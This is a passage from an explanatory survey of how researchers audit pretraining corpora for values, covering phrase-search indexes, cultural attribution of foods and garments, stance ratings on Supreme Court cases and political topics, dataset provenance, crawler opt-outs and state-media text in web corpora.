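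Infini-gram mini also searches raw characters instead of tokens. This solves the problem with quotation marks, but a search for "obey" now counts "disobey" as well.

The smaller index made it possible to cover 83 terabytes of text. Liu lists The Pile, DCLM-baseline and seven complete Common Crawl snapshots from January to July 2025. Indexing the text would have taken one machine 99 days, or 137 machines 19 hours. The snapshots are unfiltered, so if a phrase is much rarer in a filtered corpus such as DCLM-baseline than in the snapshots, a filter may have removed it. The comparison is rough, though, because DCLM-baseline comes from older snapshots and the web has changed since.

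### Inexact matches

An auditor may want to know whether a corpus contains a particular speech or sermon, even if somebody has changed a few words. Xu and colleagues had a similar problem when they checked whether the questions from 24 tests of language models had leaked onto the web, where a model might learn the answers in training. They cut each question into overlapping strings of 50 characters, starting a new one at every word, and searched for each string separately. If at least 80% of the strings occurred somewhere in the corpus, they counted the question as present. By this measure, a web crawl contained up to 74.2% of the questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

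This method tolerates small changes, because altering one word only stops the strings that contain it from matching. A handful of changes would make little difference to a sermon of several hundred words. But the matching strings can come from different documents, so a passage made up of stock phrases could pass the test even if nobody had published it as a whole. Xu and colleagues had a language model compare each match with the surrounding text to catch false positives.

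Searching by meaning requires a different kind of index. A neural network turns each passage into a list of numbers, called a vector, so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. Storing these vectors may be feasible. If each of Dolma's 4.4 billion documents had one vector of 1,000 two-byte numbers, the vectors would take up about 9 terabytes, less than half the size of infini-gram's index. However, someone would first have to run the network over the entire corpus, and a single vector for a long document would blur together all its topics. The search would also return a ranked list with no natural cut-off, so it wouldn't produce a count as an exact search does.

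### What's In My Big Data?

Before infini-gram, most search tools covered a single corpus. For example, the ROOTS search tool, which Aleksandra Piktus and colleagues released in 2023, covered the corpus behind BLOOM, an open multilingual model. Elazar and colleagues built What's In My Big Data? (WIMBD) to compare corpora. They applied it to ten, including C4, The Pile, RedPajama, two collections of scientific papers, a set of image captions and a collection of computer code.

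WIMBD has two parts. The search part uses Elasticsearch, a commercial search engine that keeps, for each word, a list of the documents that contain it. The counting part reads the whole corpus, dividing it among many processors and adding up their results. This is slower than searching an index, but it can count things that are not fixed phrases, such as document lengths or a classifier's output.

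Elazar and colleagues used these two parts for sixteen analyses. Most concern problems in the data, such as duplicates, leaked test questions and telephone numbers. Several give indirect evidence about values by showing where the text came from. For example, C4 draws on 15.7 million websites, and even the largest supplies less than 0.05% of it, so a list of its top sites would reveal little about the values in the text. In the five corpora that include web addresses, most pages are on servers in the United States, and most of the rest are in other English-speaking countries.

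Another analysis estimated when people wrote the documents. Most of RedPajama dated from the five years before the study. For corpora without reliable dates, Elazar and colleagues dated a sample of 10,000 documents by the year the Internet Archive first recorded the web address or the year the document entered the corpus, whichever was earlier. A Victorian sermon put online in 2009 would therefore count as a text from 2009 or later.

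Only two of the sixteen analyses deal directly with value-laden content. One measured toxic language, using the word list and the classifier that gave such different results for C4. The most toxic corpus by the word list was peS2o, a collection of scientific papers, with matches in 17% of its documents. Elazar and colleagues call this result perhaps surprising. Their other figures suggest that it mostly reflects the length of scientific papers.

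| Corpus | Median tokens per document | Documents with a match | Matches per million tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| peS2o (scientific papers) | 4,582 | 17.0% | 140 |
| OpenWebText (pages linked on Reddit) | 634 | 13.8% | 480 |
| OSCAR (web pages) | 423 | 9.0% | 510 |
| The Pile | 361 | 7.7% | 310 |
| LAION-2B-en (image captions) | 10 | 0.9% | 950 |
| C4 (filtered web pages) | 227 | 0.01% | 1 |

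A 4,500-token paper has far more chances to contain a match than a ten-token caption. Per million tokens, the papers have less than a third as many matches as OpenWebText, and the captions have the most. The matched words in the papers may not be abusive, since the list contains terms that are only "possibly offensive", some of which probably have ordinary scientific uses.

In the other analysis, Elazar and colleagues studied how writers describe groups of people. They collected sentences that contained gendered pronouns, names of religions, or phrases that combine a racial term with a word such as "man" or "people". They used a program to score each sentence as positive or negative, then averaged the scores. Most terms scored neutral or slightly positive, but terms that included "black" were more negative in every corpus they tested.

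This result is hard to interpret because sentiment differs from stance. A sentence that condemns the lynching of a black man is likely to score as negative, although its writer sides with the victim. The averages also depend on the method. An earlier analysis of The Pile found slightly negative sentiment for most terms. Elazar and colleagues attribute the difference to the earlier analysis having scored only the words that most often appeared near each term. If the method can change the sign of the result, the small differences between groups deserve little weight, though the consistent gap for "black" is harder to dismiss.

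### What a count of words leaves out

Exact search works best on long, distinctive strings. A match for a whole paragraph of a speech shows unambiguously that the corpus contains it. Audits of values usually involve shorter phrases. For example, researchers have used these indexes to study how often corpora mention particular cultures and court cases. Counts of short phrases can be misleading in several ways.

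An exact-word search can count sentences that deny a claim along with those that assert it. For example, a search for "wives should obey their husbands" also matches "Nobody now believes that wives should obey their husbands". Excluding matches that come straight after "not" would not remove this one, because the sentence doesn't contain that word.

Writers also quote views they reject. In 1837, the American senator John C. Calhoun called slavery "a positive good". A search for that phrase near the word "slavery" would find his speech, but probably many more textbooks and essays that quote it to explain or condemn it. The count would measure how famous the phrase is rather than how many writers agree with it.

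Irony is harder to detect, even when the whole document is available. In *A Modest Proposal* (1729), Jonathan Swift recommends young children as "a most delicious, nourishing, and wholesome food". The words are his own and contain no negation, so nothing in the string indicates that he is attacking callousness towards the Irish poor.

An auditor can correct for negation, quotation and irony by reading a random sample of the matches. If a phrase has 10,000 matches and 60 of the 200 sampled endorse the idea, then about 3,000 of all the matches do, give or take 600. The sample has to be random because Infini-gram sorts matches by the words that follow, so the first 200 might all continue in the same way, and many of them could be copies of one text. Elazar and colleagues corrected their counts of telephone numbers this way. In The Pile, 58.5 million strings looked like telephone numbers, but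 only 65 of the 100 they checked were real, so they estimated that it contained 38 million real ones. Among the matches in the image captions, only 7% were real.

Copies can greatly inflate a count. In OSCAR, Elazar and colleagues found 1.8 million copies of a notice that begins "In order to login you must be registered". An auditor who counted "you must" as the language of duty would get at least 1.8 million matches from this notice alone. Removing duplicate documents solves only part of the problem. C4 has no exact duplicates, yet "You can follow any responses to this entry through", a line that blogging software adds to pages, occurs 784,000 times in it. Whether to count copies depends on the question. They exaggerate how many people hold a view, but a model is trained on every copy.

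Searches also miss relevant text, often because of spelling, and reading the matches can't reveal these errors. A search for "virtue" misses "vertue", which was a normal spelling in the seventeenth century. Old books also used a long form of the letter *s* that looks like an *f*, so software that reads scanned pages may turn "sin" into "fin". An auditor can search for several spellings at once, but has to think of them all.

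Small formatting differences also matter when the string is long. The corpus mC4-en was supposed to include C4, which has about 9% as many documents. But when Elazar and colleagues looked for identical documents, they found that only 0.04% of mC4-en's documents were also in C4. The two corpora probably share many more pages than that, with slightly different text.

Paraphrase causes larger gaps. In many modern Bibles, the commandment in the toy corpus reads "You shall not murder", which shares only the word "not" with the older version. A parent who writes that children should do as they are told is recommending obedience without using the word. Adding phrases to the search helps, but an idea can be expressed in any number of ways, and the auditor can't tell from a count how many of them the search missed.

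To search for something, an auditor also has to know what people called it. The word "homosexual" only entered English in the 1890s, so a search for it would find almost nothing in earlier texts, even though Victorian lawyers wrote about the subject as "unnatural offences". Looking up what follows a phrase such as "it is a sin to" can uncover words the auditor did not expect, but only from writers who used that phrase. WIMBD can list the most common phrases in a corpus without a query, but some are just punctuation, such as the row of ten hyphens that is the most common ten-token sequence in The Pile.

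## What word searches have shown about cultures and political disputes

Some researchers do more than count matches. They retrieve the documents that contain terms from a list, then assess each document with a formula or a language model. The results still depend on who wrote the list and how they wrote it.

### Dinner and clothes in 110 cultures

A language model asked what Indians eat may well answer biryani. Li, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, investigated whether such answers come from training documents that link the food with the country. They gave OLMo-7B, an open model trained on Dolma, unfinished lines such as "My neighbor is Japanese. At dinner, my neighbor probably likes to eat". The model completed each line 300 times for each of 110 cultures (in practice, nationalities), and did the same for a line about clothes.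 A second model extracted 2,370 foods and 1,002 garments from the completions. The researchers used these items and the names of the cultures as search terms.

The method, called MEMOED, first decides whether a document that contains both a food and a culture's name really connects them. A signal-to-noise score compares the culture with its rivals in the same document:

score = log₂ (mentions of this culture / mentions of all other cultures)

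A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. The score is 0 if the document mentions the culture as often as all the others combined, and −1 if half as often. A document with a score of 0 or more counts as evidence if the culture and the food appear within 2,048 tokens of each other, the longest stretch of text OLMo-7B handles at once. If the score is between −1 and 0, they must appear within two sentences of each other. A document with a score below −1 never counts.

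Four invented documents that mention biryani show how the tests work.

| Document | Mentions of India | Mentions of other countries | Score for India | Nearest mention of India to "biryani" | Counts for India? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recipe | 6 | 3 | 1.0 | 40 tokens away | Yes |
| Restaurant guide | 2 | 3 | −0.6 | Same sentence | Yes |
| Family memoir | 2 | 3 | −0.6 | Ten sentences away | No |
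| Airline menu | 1 | 10 | −3.3 | Same sentence | No |

MEMOED next calculates a contribution score for each culture, which is the share of all documents containing "biryani" that count for that culture. Suppose the model offered biryani for 20 cultures, and the contribution scores are 0.40 for India, 0.10 for Pakistan and 0.01 for each of the other 18. MEMOED converts these into z-scores, which measure how many standard deviations each score lies above the average. India's would be about 4.2 and Pakistan's about 0.8. The threshold is 2.6, so biryani would count as "memorised" for India alone.

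Li and colleagues classified biryani as memorised for India. The model offered it next most often for Pakistan, and they treat this as a generalisation from India, although biryani is also a common dish in Pakistan. They classify kimono, memorised for Japan, in the same way when the model offers it for South Korea.

The threshold makes it harder to count items that several cultures share. Among *n* values, no z-score can exceed √(*n* − 1), so an item the model offers for six or seven cultures can never reach 2.6, however strongly the corpus ties it to one of them. An item that belongs equally to two cultures can count for both only if the model offers it for at least 16. For items offered for five cultures or fewer, Li and colleagues use a separate rule that picks the culture with the highest contribution score if that score is above 1/110. Their main correlations hardly changed when they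 repeated part of the analysis with a threshold of 2, so excluding items offered for six or seven cultures probably matters more for individual dishes than for the overall pattern.

By this measure, the model had memorised 46% of the distinct foods and 26% of the distinct garments for at least one culture, but it produced most of these rarely. On average, they made up only 4% of its answers about food and less than 1% about clothes. Items it offered for at least half of all cultures, such as chicken, rice and jeans, made up 79% of the food answers and 91% of the clothing answers.

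Cultures mentioned in more documents tended to have more memorised items, with a rank correlation of 0.67 for food and 0.54 for clothing (1 would mean that the two rankings were identical). Of the 110 cultures, 13 had no memorised food and 65 had no memorised garment. About 42% of the food answers for Mexico were memorised items, compared with none for Trinidad. For Yemen, which had no memorised garments, about a fifth of the clothing answers were items memorised for other cultures.

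Li and colleagues checked the labels by asking 257 people living in the United States, each born in one of eight countries, whether each item was emblematic of their culture. MEMOED's labels matched their answers fairly well for clothing, with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.85, and less well for food, at 0.67. In some disagreements the search was arguably right, as when it linked the business suit to Japan, where many people wear one although nobody would call it a Japanese emblem. Li and colleagues could recruit enough people from only eight cultures, so the check can't show whether the blanks for Yemen or Trinidad are correct.

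Food and clothing suit word searches because they have names and vary widely between cultures, but they are a weak proxy for values. People who eat the same food may disagree about divorce, and a corpus could contain thousands of recipes for a country's dishes without one argument about how its people should live. The text may also come from outside the country, since foreigners write about sushi and kimonos in English too.

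The hijab is an exception because it is both a garment and a subject of moral dispute. MEMOED labels its association with Iran as memorised. In documents that mention the hijab, Iran and Saudi Arabia together, the main topics include women, rights, government and politics. Articles defending compulsory veiling and articles condemning it would both count as evidence linking the hijab to Iran. This evidence is enough to explain why a model associates the two, but an auditor of values would need to know which side each article took.

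### Opinions on Supreme Court cases

Shanshan Xu, Santosh T.Y.S.S and colleagues (2025), in *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, did try to identify sides. They used 32 US Supreme Court cases on subjects such as abortion, gun control and voting. Political scientists had already asked at least 1,500 Americans about each case. One question was whether states could ban in-person religious gatherings during the COVID-19 pandemic. The Court ruled against such a ban, and 54% of respondents agreed with the Court, including 77% of Republicans and 29% of Democrats.

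For each case, the team searched five open corpora (Dolma, RedPajama, OSCAR, C4 and The Pile) with WIMBD. The search terms combined a few topic words, mostly from the survey's data, with the names of the two parties. For *Baze v. Rees*, a 2008 case about execution by lethal injection, the terms were "lethal injection", "capital punishment", "Baze" and "Rees".

These searches found few documents. Dolma had 1,360 matches for *Baze v. Rees*. The phrase "capital punishment" must occur in far more documents, so the search presumably also required the parties' names. It would find lawyers, journalists and campaigners discussing the case, but miss a sermon against executions that never mentions it.

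The team then dropped documents of more than 4,000 words, which were too long for the model to read. Texts such as full court opinions were probably dropped most often. For *Baze v. Rees*, 927 documents remained according to the paper's appendix, though the main text gives 206. For *McDonald v. Chicago*, about a ban on handguns, 1,570 of 5,903 remained. Across all 32 cases, the appendix lists about 14,800 documents from Dolma, with as few as 57 for one case.

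Llama-3-70B, an open model from Meta, rated each remaining document from 1 (strongly against the ruling) to 5 (strongly in favour), or marked it as unrelated. In the paper's sample prompt, however, the question is whether a document supports letting governments ban handguns. Because the Court ruled against such bans, an auditor would have to reverse that score to measure support for the ruling.

A research assistant labelled 60 documents by hand (the main text says 80), and these labels had a rank correlation of 0.68 with Llama's ratings. On 20 of the documents, the correlation between the assistant's labels and those of the paper's first author was 0.76. Llama's ratings matched the assistant's labels almost as closely as the first author's did, but the samples are small for 32 disputes.

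The team also asked eight chat models the survey questions, using six wordings per question and collecting five answers to each wording. For each case, they calculated the share of a model's 30 answers that supported the ruling. They then correlated these shares, across the 32 cases, with the average stance in each corpus and with the survey results.

The clearest result concerns two versions of OLMo, the only models in the study whose exact training corpus, Dolma, was examined. Their answers correlated with the stances in Dolma at 0.63 and 0.57, both significantly higher than their correlations with the opinions of any group of surveyed Americans. Llama-3-70B's answers correlated at 0.53 with the stances in RedPajama, which resembles its training data, and at 0.48 with the opinions of Democrats. A test for overlapping correlations found no significant difference between the two.

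Other models fit the pattern less well. T0, an older model trained on a version of C4, did not correlate significantly with any corpus, though it did with the public as a whole. BLOOMZ, a multilingual model, did not correlate significantly with its own training sources. Shanshan Xu and colleagues suggest that text in other languages may have shaped its opinions.

GPT-4o also matched Dolma, RedPajama and OSCAR better than it matched the surveyed Americans, but OpenAI has not disclosed the model's training data. The stances in the three corpora are highly correlated, so GPT-4o's match may only mean that large collections of web text contain similar stances. If so, OLMo's match with Dolma is weak evidence that Dolma in particular shaped OLMo's stances.

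Llama-3-70B's own opinions could also have influenced its ratings of the documents. If so, every corpus would seem to share those opinions and to agree with any other model that held similar ones. The hand-labelled sample makes a large distortion less likely, but a correlation of 0.68 does not rule out a smaller one. A second judge from a different company would have been a useful check.

### Fifteen political topics in C4

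In *From Data to Model in Bias* (2026), researchers at three South Korean universities examined documents on 15 politically sensitive topics in C4. They used a language model to rate each document's position between left and right and its stance towards the topic. They report that the documents generally leaned left and supportive, most strongly on social questions such as gender equality, abortion rights and LGBTQ rights. Documents on economic topics were closer to balanced.

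"Balanced" has a stricter meaning here than usual. The researchers used equivalence tests, which check whether the data can rule out a difference larger than a chosen margin. Most statistical tests look for a difference, and a small sample may fail to show one that exists. The researchers also corrected for running many tests at once.

OwnYourAI's *Unveiling Political Bias in C4*, an AI consultancy's secondhand summary of the study, reports that texts leaned left on 11 of the 15 topics (73%) and were supportive on 12 (80%). The death penalty was an exception, with texts mostly against it, while texts on the free market were supportive and leaned right.

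The ratings came from a model playing several "personas", characters with set political views. OwnYourAI describes four personas reading one article on tax reform. A left-wing and a right-wing opponent of tax rises both rated the article's stance on raising taxes −0.8, while a left-wing supporter rated it 0 and a right-wing supporter 0.5. The separate ratings show that the personas disagreed about what the article meant. A single rating would not show this, and the average of the four, about −0.3, would suggest a mildly critical article. All four personas are the same model following different instructions, so they may miss the same things.

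### How the terms select the result

The names of the topics could explain some of the supportive lean, if they determined which documents the researchers found. "Abortion rights" and "gender equality" are mostly supporters' phrases. Opponents of abortion tend to write about "the unborn" or "the right to life", so a search for "abortion rights" would miss much of what they write. The free market fits this explanation too, since people who dislike it are more likely to write about "capitalism".

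The Supreme Court study partly avoids this problem by using the names of the parties, as in *Baze v. Rees*, which supporters and opponents of a ruling both use. But some of the topic words paired with the names are one side's terms. For a case about a federal ban on a method of late abortion, the list included "partial birth abortion", a phrase that opponents of the method made popular and doctors generally avoid.

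One pair of searches suggests how much the choice of search terms might matter. In *Brnovich v. Democratic National Committee*, the Court upheld two Arizona voting rules, and the survey had a separate question on each. For the rule on votes cast in the wrong precinct, the search terms included "provisional ballot", and the documents found in Dolma averaged 2.27 out of 5. For the rule against letting third parties collect ballots, the terms included "ballot harvesting", a name used mainly by critics of the practice, and the average was 4.42. About half the public agreed with the Court on each rule. Other differences between the two questions may explain much of the gap, but a second search using "ballot collection" would have shown how much was due to the critics' phrase.

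The team tested robustness differently, by repeatedly removing a random fifth of the retrieved documents and recalculating the averages. They found no significant shift, which shows that a few odd documents did not drive the results. The test did not cover documents that other keywords would have retrieved, and the team acknowledge that different keywords might change their estimates.

Search terms can also change how common a kind of text appears. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, reports that 1.64% of the Chinese documents in CulturaX matched text coordinated by the Chinese state. The share was much higher among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, so an auditor who started by searching for leaders' names would greatly overestimate the share in the whole corpus.

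Even a neutral search term may have a second meaning. A search for the country of Turkey that ignores capital letters also retrieves text about the bird. The problem is worse in Arabic, which has no capitals and in which many personal names are also ordinary words. "Amal", for example, means "hope". *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models* (2025) reports counts of names and foods in the Arabic and English parts of mC4, a multilingual web corpus. Models answered questions best about items that occurred roughly 1,000 to 100,000 times and did worse on rarer and more common ones. The researchers then examined words with several senses as a possible cause. If many occurrences of a name are the ordinary word, the count overstates how often it appears as a name.

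Li and colleagues compiled their list of foods and garments from the model's answers, which kept their own assumptions about each culture out of it. But this method would miss a Yemeni garment that appears in Dolma but never in OLMo-7B's answers.

MEMOED needs a culture's name near the item, so it works best for customs that writers treat as foreign or distinctive. The United States is among the cultures mentioned most in Dolma, yet about 96% of the clothing answers for Americans were generic items such as jeans and shirts, and only 3% were memorised items. People who write about jeans in the United States seldom add that jeans are American. *You are grounded!* (2020), a study of how models treat people's names, cites earlier research on the same tendency. Because people rarely state the obvious, unusual events are over-represented in text.

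The same difficulty probably affects searches for political and moral norms. People name a dispute when they argue about it, and the Supreme Court hears cases because somebody objected, but a norm that nearly everyone in a corpus accepts may have no name to search for. None of the three studies has a method for finding such norms.

The Supreme Court and C4 studies deal better than MEMOED with the objection that mentioning something is not endorsing it, because they rate stance, which at least separates support from opposition. MEMOED only filters out weak connections, and it misses some. Li and colleagues extracted the main topics of documents that passed the filter and mentioned kimonos, Japan and El Salvador together. The keywords included "martial", "dell" and "laptop", so some of these documents were probably about karate uniforms or computers.

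No one appears to have published a similar search for religious or moral texts in these corpora. In the closest work, Elazar and colleagues scored sentences that name religions, which measures tone rather than belief. Scripture would be fairly easy to find by searching for whole verses. Ordinary moral advice would be much harder to find, because a duty such as obedience to parents has no label like *Baze v. Rees*, which people on every side use and which rarely means anything else.

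An auditor can avoid search terms by labelling every document in a random sample, as in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*. The sample also includes texts that assume a norm without naming it, but it would most likely miss a subject as rare as *Baze v. Rees*.

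## Tracing text to its source

An auditor can also estimate what a text is likely to contain from some of its provenance, which is its author, publisher, date and route into the corpus. For example, someone who knows a newspaper's politics can often guess its position on a strike without reading the article. A provenance audit needs no search terms, so it avoids the slant they can introduce, and it works in languages the auditor can't read. But the estimate only reflects what a publisher usually prints, and it depends on somebody having studied that publisher.

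Researchers have traced text by recording who made each dataset, checking web addresses against a list of publishers, and looking for passages copied from text of known origin.

### Records of who made a dataset

The Data Provenance Initiative, a collective of volunteer researchers, compiles records of where datasets come from. Its first audit, *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023), recorded the licence, sources and creators of 1,858 text datasets. The work is slow because people lose the documentation when they repackage datasets. Annotators sometimes had to follow a chain of code repositories, websites and papers to find a dataset's origin.

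*Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (Longpre, Singh and colleagues, 2024) extended the audit to 3,717 text datasets containing 2.1 trillion tokens. The datasets cover 502 languages and come from organisations in 60 countries, but North American and European organisations released 93% of the tokens, and African and South American ones less than 0.2%. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every country has an equal share and 1 when one country has everything, was 0.92 for text. It has not changed significantly since 2013, although the number of countries has grown every year.

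These figures suggest that people in a few rich countries choose most of the text, but they don't show who wrote it. The records list the organisation that released a dataset for machine learning as its "creator", and use the country where that organisation has its headquarters. A dataset of proverbs that a Canadian university collected from Hausa speakers would therefore count as North American. Developers use the text datasets after pretraining, so the 93% does not describe a pretraining corpus such as Dolma.

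By 2024, machine-written text was the fifth-largest source of tokens in these datasets, and most of the leading models that produced it were OpenAI's. An auditor who traces such text to the model that wrote it can go no further, because that model's training data is secret.

### Publishers that turn crawlers away

In *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024), the Initiative also examined about 14,000 web domains that supplied text to the pretraining corpora C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. Nearly 4,000 were the largest by number of tokens, and the rest were a random sample. News sites and periodicals made up half of the largest domains but 5% of the random sample, which consisted mostly of sites belonging to organisations or private individuals.

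Longpre and colleagues estimate that sites of organisations and individuals supply 46% to 57% of the tokens in the three corpora, and news sites only 12% to 23%. This makes a provenance audit difficult, because researchers have rated the politics of many newspapers but of very few small-business websites or parish newsletters. Even allowing for the wide margins of error, a list of well-known publishers would leave out most of the text.

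They also tracked changes in robots.txt, a file in which a site's owner asks crawlers to stay away from some or all of the site. In mid-2023, about 1% of the tokens in the three corpora came from domains that barred at least one crawler run by an AI company or a web archive from all their pages. By April 2024, the share was 5% to 7%. For news sites among the largest domains, the share rose from 3% to nearly 45% in a year.

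The 45% figure overstates how much open corpora will lose, because a site counts as restricted if it bars any one of these crawlers. Among the largest domains in C4, sites holding 25.9% of the tokens barred OpenAI's crawlers, but sites holding only 13.3% barred Common Crawl's. Compliance with robots.txt is voluntary, and new restrictions do not remove pages from existing corpora.

Reputable news sites are more likely than misinformation sites to block AI crawlers. In *Is Misinformation More Open?*, Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025) compared 3,179 reputable news sites with 493 misinformation sites, using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, which assesses the accuracy and political slant of news outlets. They found that 60.0% of the reputable sites completely blocked at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. The share of reputable sites doing so had risen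 from 23% in September 2023. Bloomberg's *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI* (2026) reports that CNN, NBC and USA Today were among 20 publishers that had opted out of Common Crawl.

Corpora made from recent crawls will contain less professional journalism than older ones unless crawlers ignore these requests or developers pay for the missing articles. It is unclear whether they will also lean more to the left or right, because the reputable group in the comparison excluded outlets that Media Bias/Fact Check places far from the political centre.

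### A list of state media outlets

A list of publishers can be more revealing when it covers one well-studied type. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) searched for state media, meaning news outlets that a government owns, runs or heavily influences. They built a dataset called WorldStateMedia.

1. They took 640 media companies from State Media Monitor, a database that sorts companies into seven levels of state control according to their funding, ownership and editorial freedom. They merged the three most controlled levels into "controlled" and the other four into "independent". Russia's RT is controlled on this scale, and the BBC is independent.
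2. A language model suggested web addresses for each company's newspapers, channels and agencies. People checked the suggestions and searched for replacements where necessary, which produced a list of 1,183 addresses.
3. They extracted every page with a matching address from FineWeb, which by then covered English crawls from 2013 to 2025, and from FineWeb-2, its counterpart for other languages.
4. They dropped countries with fewer than 10,000 of these pages, and languages with fewer than 100,000 pages from all sources together.

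This left 118 million pages from 136 countries in 114 languages. About two thirds of the pages are in English, and the controlled share of those rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025.

Most of the rise in the controlled share happened in two jumps. The first came in autumn 2016, when the share rose from 36% in one crawl to 60% in the next, about a month later. Controlled pages more than doubled while independent ones held steady. Li and colleagues attribute this jump to more controlled content, but governments can hardly have doubled their output in a month. The crawler probably began to fetch more of what they had already published, so the figures could overstate how much propaganda governments have added to the web.

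The second jump, in 2024, happened instead because independent outlets opted out of crawling. The number of pages from these outlets fell several-fold, while the number of controlled pages changed far less. For example, if a crawl has 70 controlled pages and 30 independent ones, and 25 of the independent ones disappear, the controlled share rises from 70% to 93% with no new controlled pages.

State media of either kind are also a tiny part of the English web. Their share of all FineWeb pages fell from 0.36% in 2013 to 0.19% in 2025, after a peak of about 0.6% in early 2017. Multiplying these shares by the ones above shows that the main change was in independent public broadcasting, which fell from about 0.22% of all English pages to 0.01%. Controlled outlets rose from about 0.14% to 0.18%.

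Li and colleagues applied State Media Monitor's 2025 labels to every earlier year. This matters most for the United States, which has more English pages in the dataset than any other country. In 2025, State Media Monitor reclassified the US Agency for Global Media, the parent of Voice of America, from independent to controlled. A Voice of America article from 2014 therefore counts as controlled, although it would have counted as independent under the 2024 labels. With the 2022 labels, the controlled share still rises, but from 33% to 82% instead of from 39% to 93%.

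FineWeb keeps copies of the same page from different crawls, so the 118 million pages come from only 58 million different addresses. In English, 79 million pages come from 21 million addresses. The number of addresses is the better guide to how much the outlets published.

### State media in smaller languages

In languages with little other text on the web, state media can make up a large part of a corpus.

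| Language | Pages in FineWeb-2 | Share from state media | Controlled share of those |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uyghur | 166,000 | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Belarusian | 2.1 million | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 1.2 million | 7.7% | 0% |
| Māori | 167,000 | 6.8% | 0% |
| Arabic | 62 million | 5.3% | 83.3% |
| Russian | 699 million | 1.0% | 94.0% |
| Chinese | 636 million | 0.2% | 74.8% |

Russian and Chinese state outlets publish a great deal, but the other text in those languages dilutes their share. Uyghur has so few pages that about 30,000 from state outlets make up more than a sixth of them. The state's role also differs between languages. In Māori and Nynorsk, one of the two written standards of Norwegian, all the state media pages come from independent public broadcasters, which may be doing the most to put those languages online.

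The controlled share in Uyghur is hard to interpret because the published figures do not divide the Uyghur pages by outlet. Chinese state outlets publish in Uyghur, and so has Radio Free Asia, which the US government funds and which gives a very different account of how China treats the Uyghurs. Both have the controlled label, Radio Free Asia because it belongs to the US Agency for Global Media. About 40% of the Uyghur pages come from outlets with no label.

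The English figures also combine pages controlled by very different governments. After the United States, the countries with the most controlled pages in English are Russia, Singapore, South Africa and Qatar, whose governments often disagree. A larger controlled share therefore doesn't mean that any particular view is more common.

### Passages copied from state-coordinated articles

An auditor who searches by a list of web addresses can find text only on the publishers' own sites. To find copies elsewhere, the auditor can look for text reuse, meaning passages copied from one document into another, with or without changes. CSMaP's study of Chinese state media, published in *Nature* in May 2026, begins with such an audit. Its five other parts examine how models behave.

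The researchers started with two collections of articles that the Chinese state had coordinated. One held 530,694 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that earlier research had traced to scripts from the central government. These came from both Party and commercial newspapers. The other held 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the political thought of Xi Jinping. After removing duplicates, the researchers compared the remaining articles, about 622,000, with 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX.

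They broke every document into overlapping sequences of five words and measured the overlap by cosine similarity. If no sequence occurs twice in the same document, the formula is

similarity = *s* / √(*a* × *b*)

where *a* and *b* are the numbers of sequences in the two documents and *s* is the number they share. Suppose an article has 400 sequences, a web page has 900, and they share 120. The similarity is 120/√(400 × 900), or 0.2, which is exactly the researchers' threshold for a match. The page has copied less than a third of the article, and the copied text makes up 13% of the page.

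A low threshold makes sense because web pages often combine an article with adverts, menus and other stories. Very long pages can still be missed. If a page contains the whole 400-sequence article but has more than 10,000 sequences in total, the similarity drops below 0.2 and the page isn't counted as a match.

Two research assistants checked the threshold by reading pairs of documents and judging whether the overlap showed copying, either from one to the other or from a shared source. For pairs just above the threshold, with similarities between 0.2 and 0.3, one assistant saw copying in 85.6% and the other in 94.8%. Their kappa across all the pairs was 0.66, so they disagreed fairly often about where copying begins. Most of the matched documents shared only some passages with the state's articles rather than reprinting them.

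By this measure, 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of CulturaX, matched at least one state-coordinated article. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the rate ranged from 3.28% to 23.98%, depending on the term. Documents about football or the weather matched at about the overall rate. The state's wording is therefore most common in text about politics, where it is most likely to matter for a model trained on this corpus.

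CSMaP describes the overall rate of state-coordinated text as about 41 times that of Chinese Wikipedia. This ratio overstates the difference because it counts state-coordinated passages copied anywhere on the web but only counts pages on Wikipedia itself. For a fairer comparison, the researchers ran the same matching procedure on the text of 745,640 Wikipedia articles. It matched 0.13% of CulturaX, which still makes state-coordinated text about 12 times as common as Wikipedia text.

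### How much a domain list misses

The researchers then checked how many of the matched documents came from a list of 3,383 Chinese news websites or from government sites, whose addresses end in gov.cn. Only 12.2% did. An auditor who relied on these sites to find state-coordinated text would have missed about seven in eight of the matched documents.

The list would also have produced many false positives. The government and news sites on it supplied 7.64% of all the Chinese documents. About 2.6% of the documents from those sites matched, only slightly more than the roughly 1.6% from all other sites. The list has a recall of about 12% and a precision of about 3%.

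A better list of propaganda outlets might improve these figures, but probably not by much, because the matches are spread across so many sites. The ten sites with the most matched documents account for less than 1% of the total. Six of them belong to the government, the Party or a state academy, including the site of the *People's Daily*. The others include a biotechnology company's site, a site for reading fiction, and a machine manufacturer's site, which has exactly as many matches as the *People's Daily* but which no one would think to put on a list of propaganda outlets.

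Different lists also give very different answers to the question of how much Chinese text comes from the state.

| What the researchers counted | Corpus | Share of Chinese pages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pages from state media outlets of any country | FineWeb-2 | 0.2% |
| Pages with a Chinese government or court address | CulturaX | 1.65% |
| Pages from Chinese government or news sites | CulturaX | 7.64% |
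| Pages sharing passages with state-coordinated articles | CulturaX | 1.64% |

The shares of 1.65% and 1.64% do not confirm each other, because at most an eighth of the matched documents can have had a government address, so the two figures describe almost entirely different pages.

CSMaP gives two explanations for matches on unexpected sites. The first is that some sites republish scripted articles. The second, which the researchers think is more common, is that official wording has become standard, so people repeat long set phrases about the Party and its leaders without copying any particular article. In Rediff's *AI Chatbots Learn From State-Controlled Media* (2026), Brandon Stewart, one of the researchers, describes how the same phrasing moves through newspapers, apps and reposts "until it looks like part of the broader information environment".

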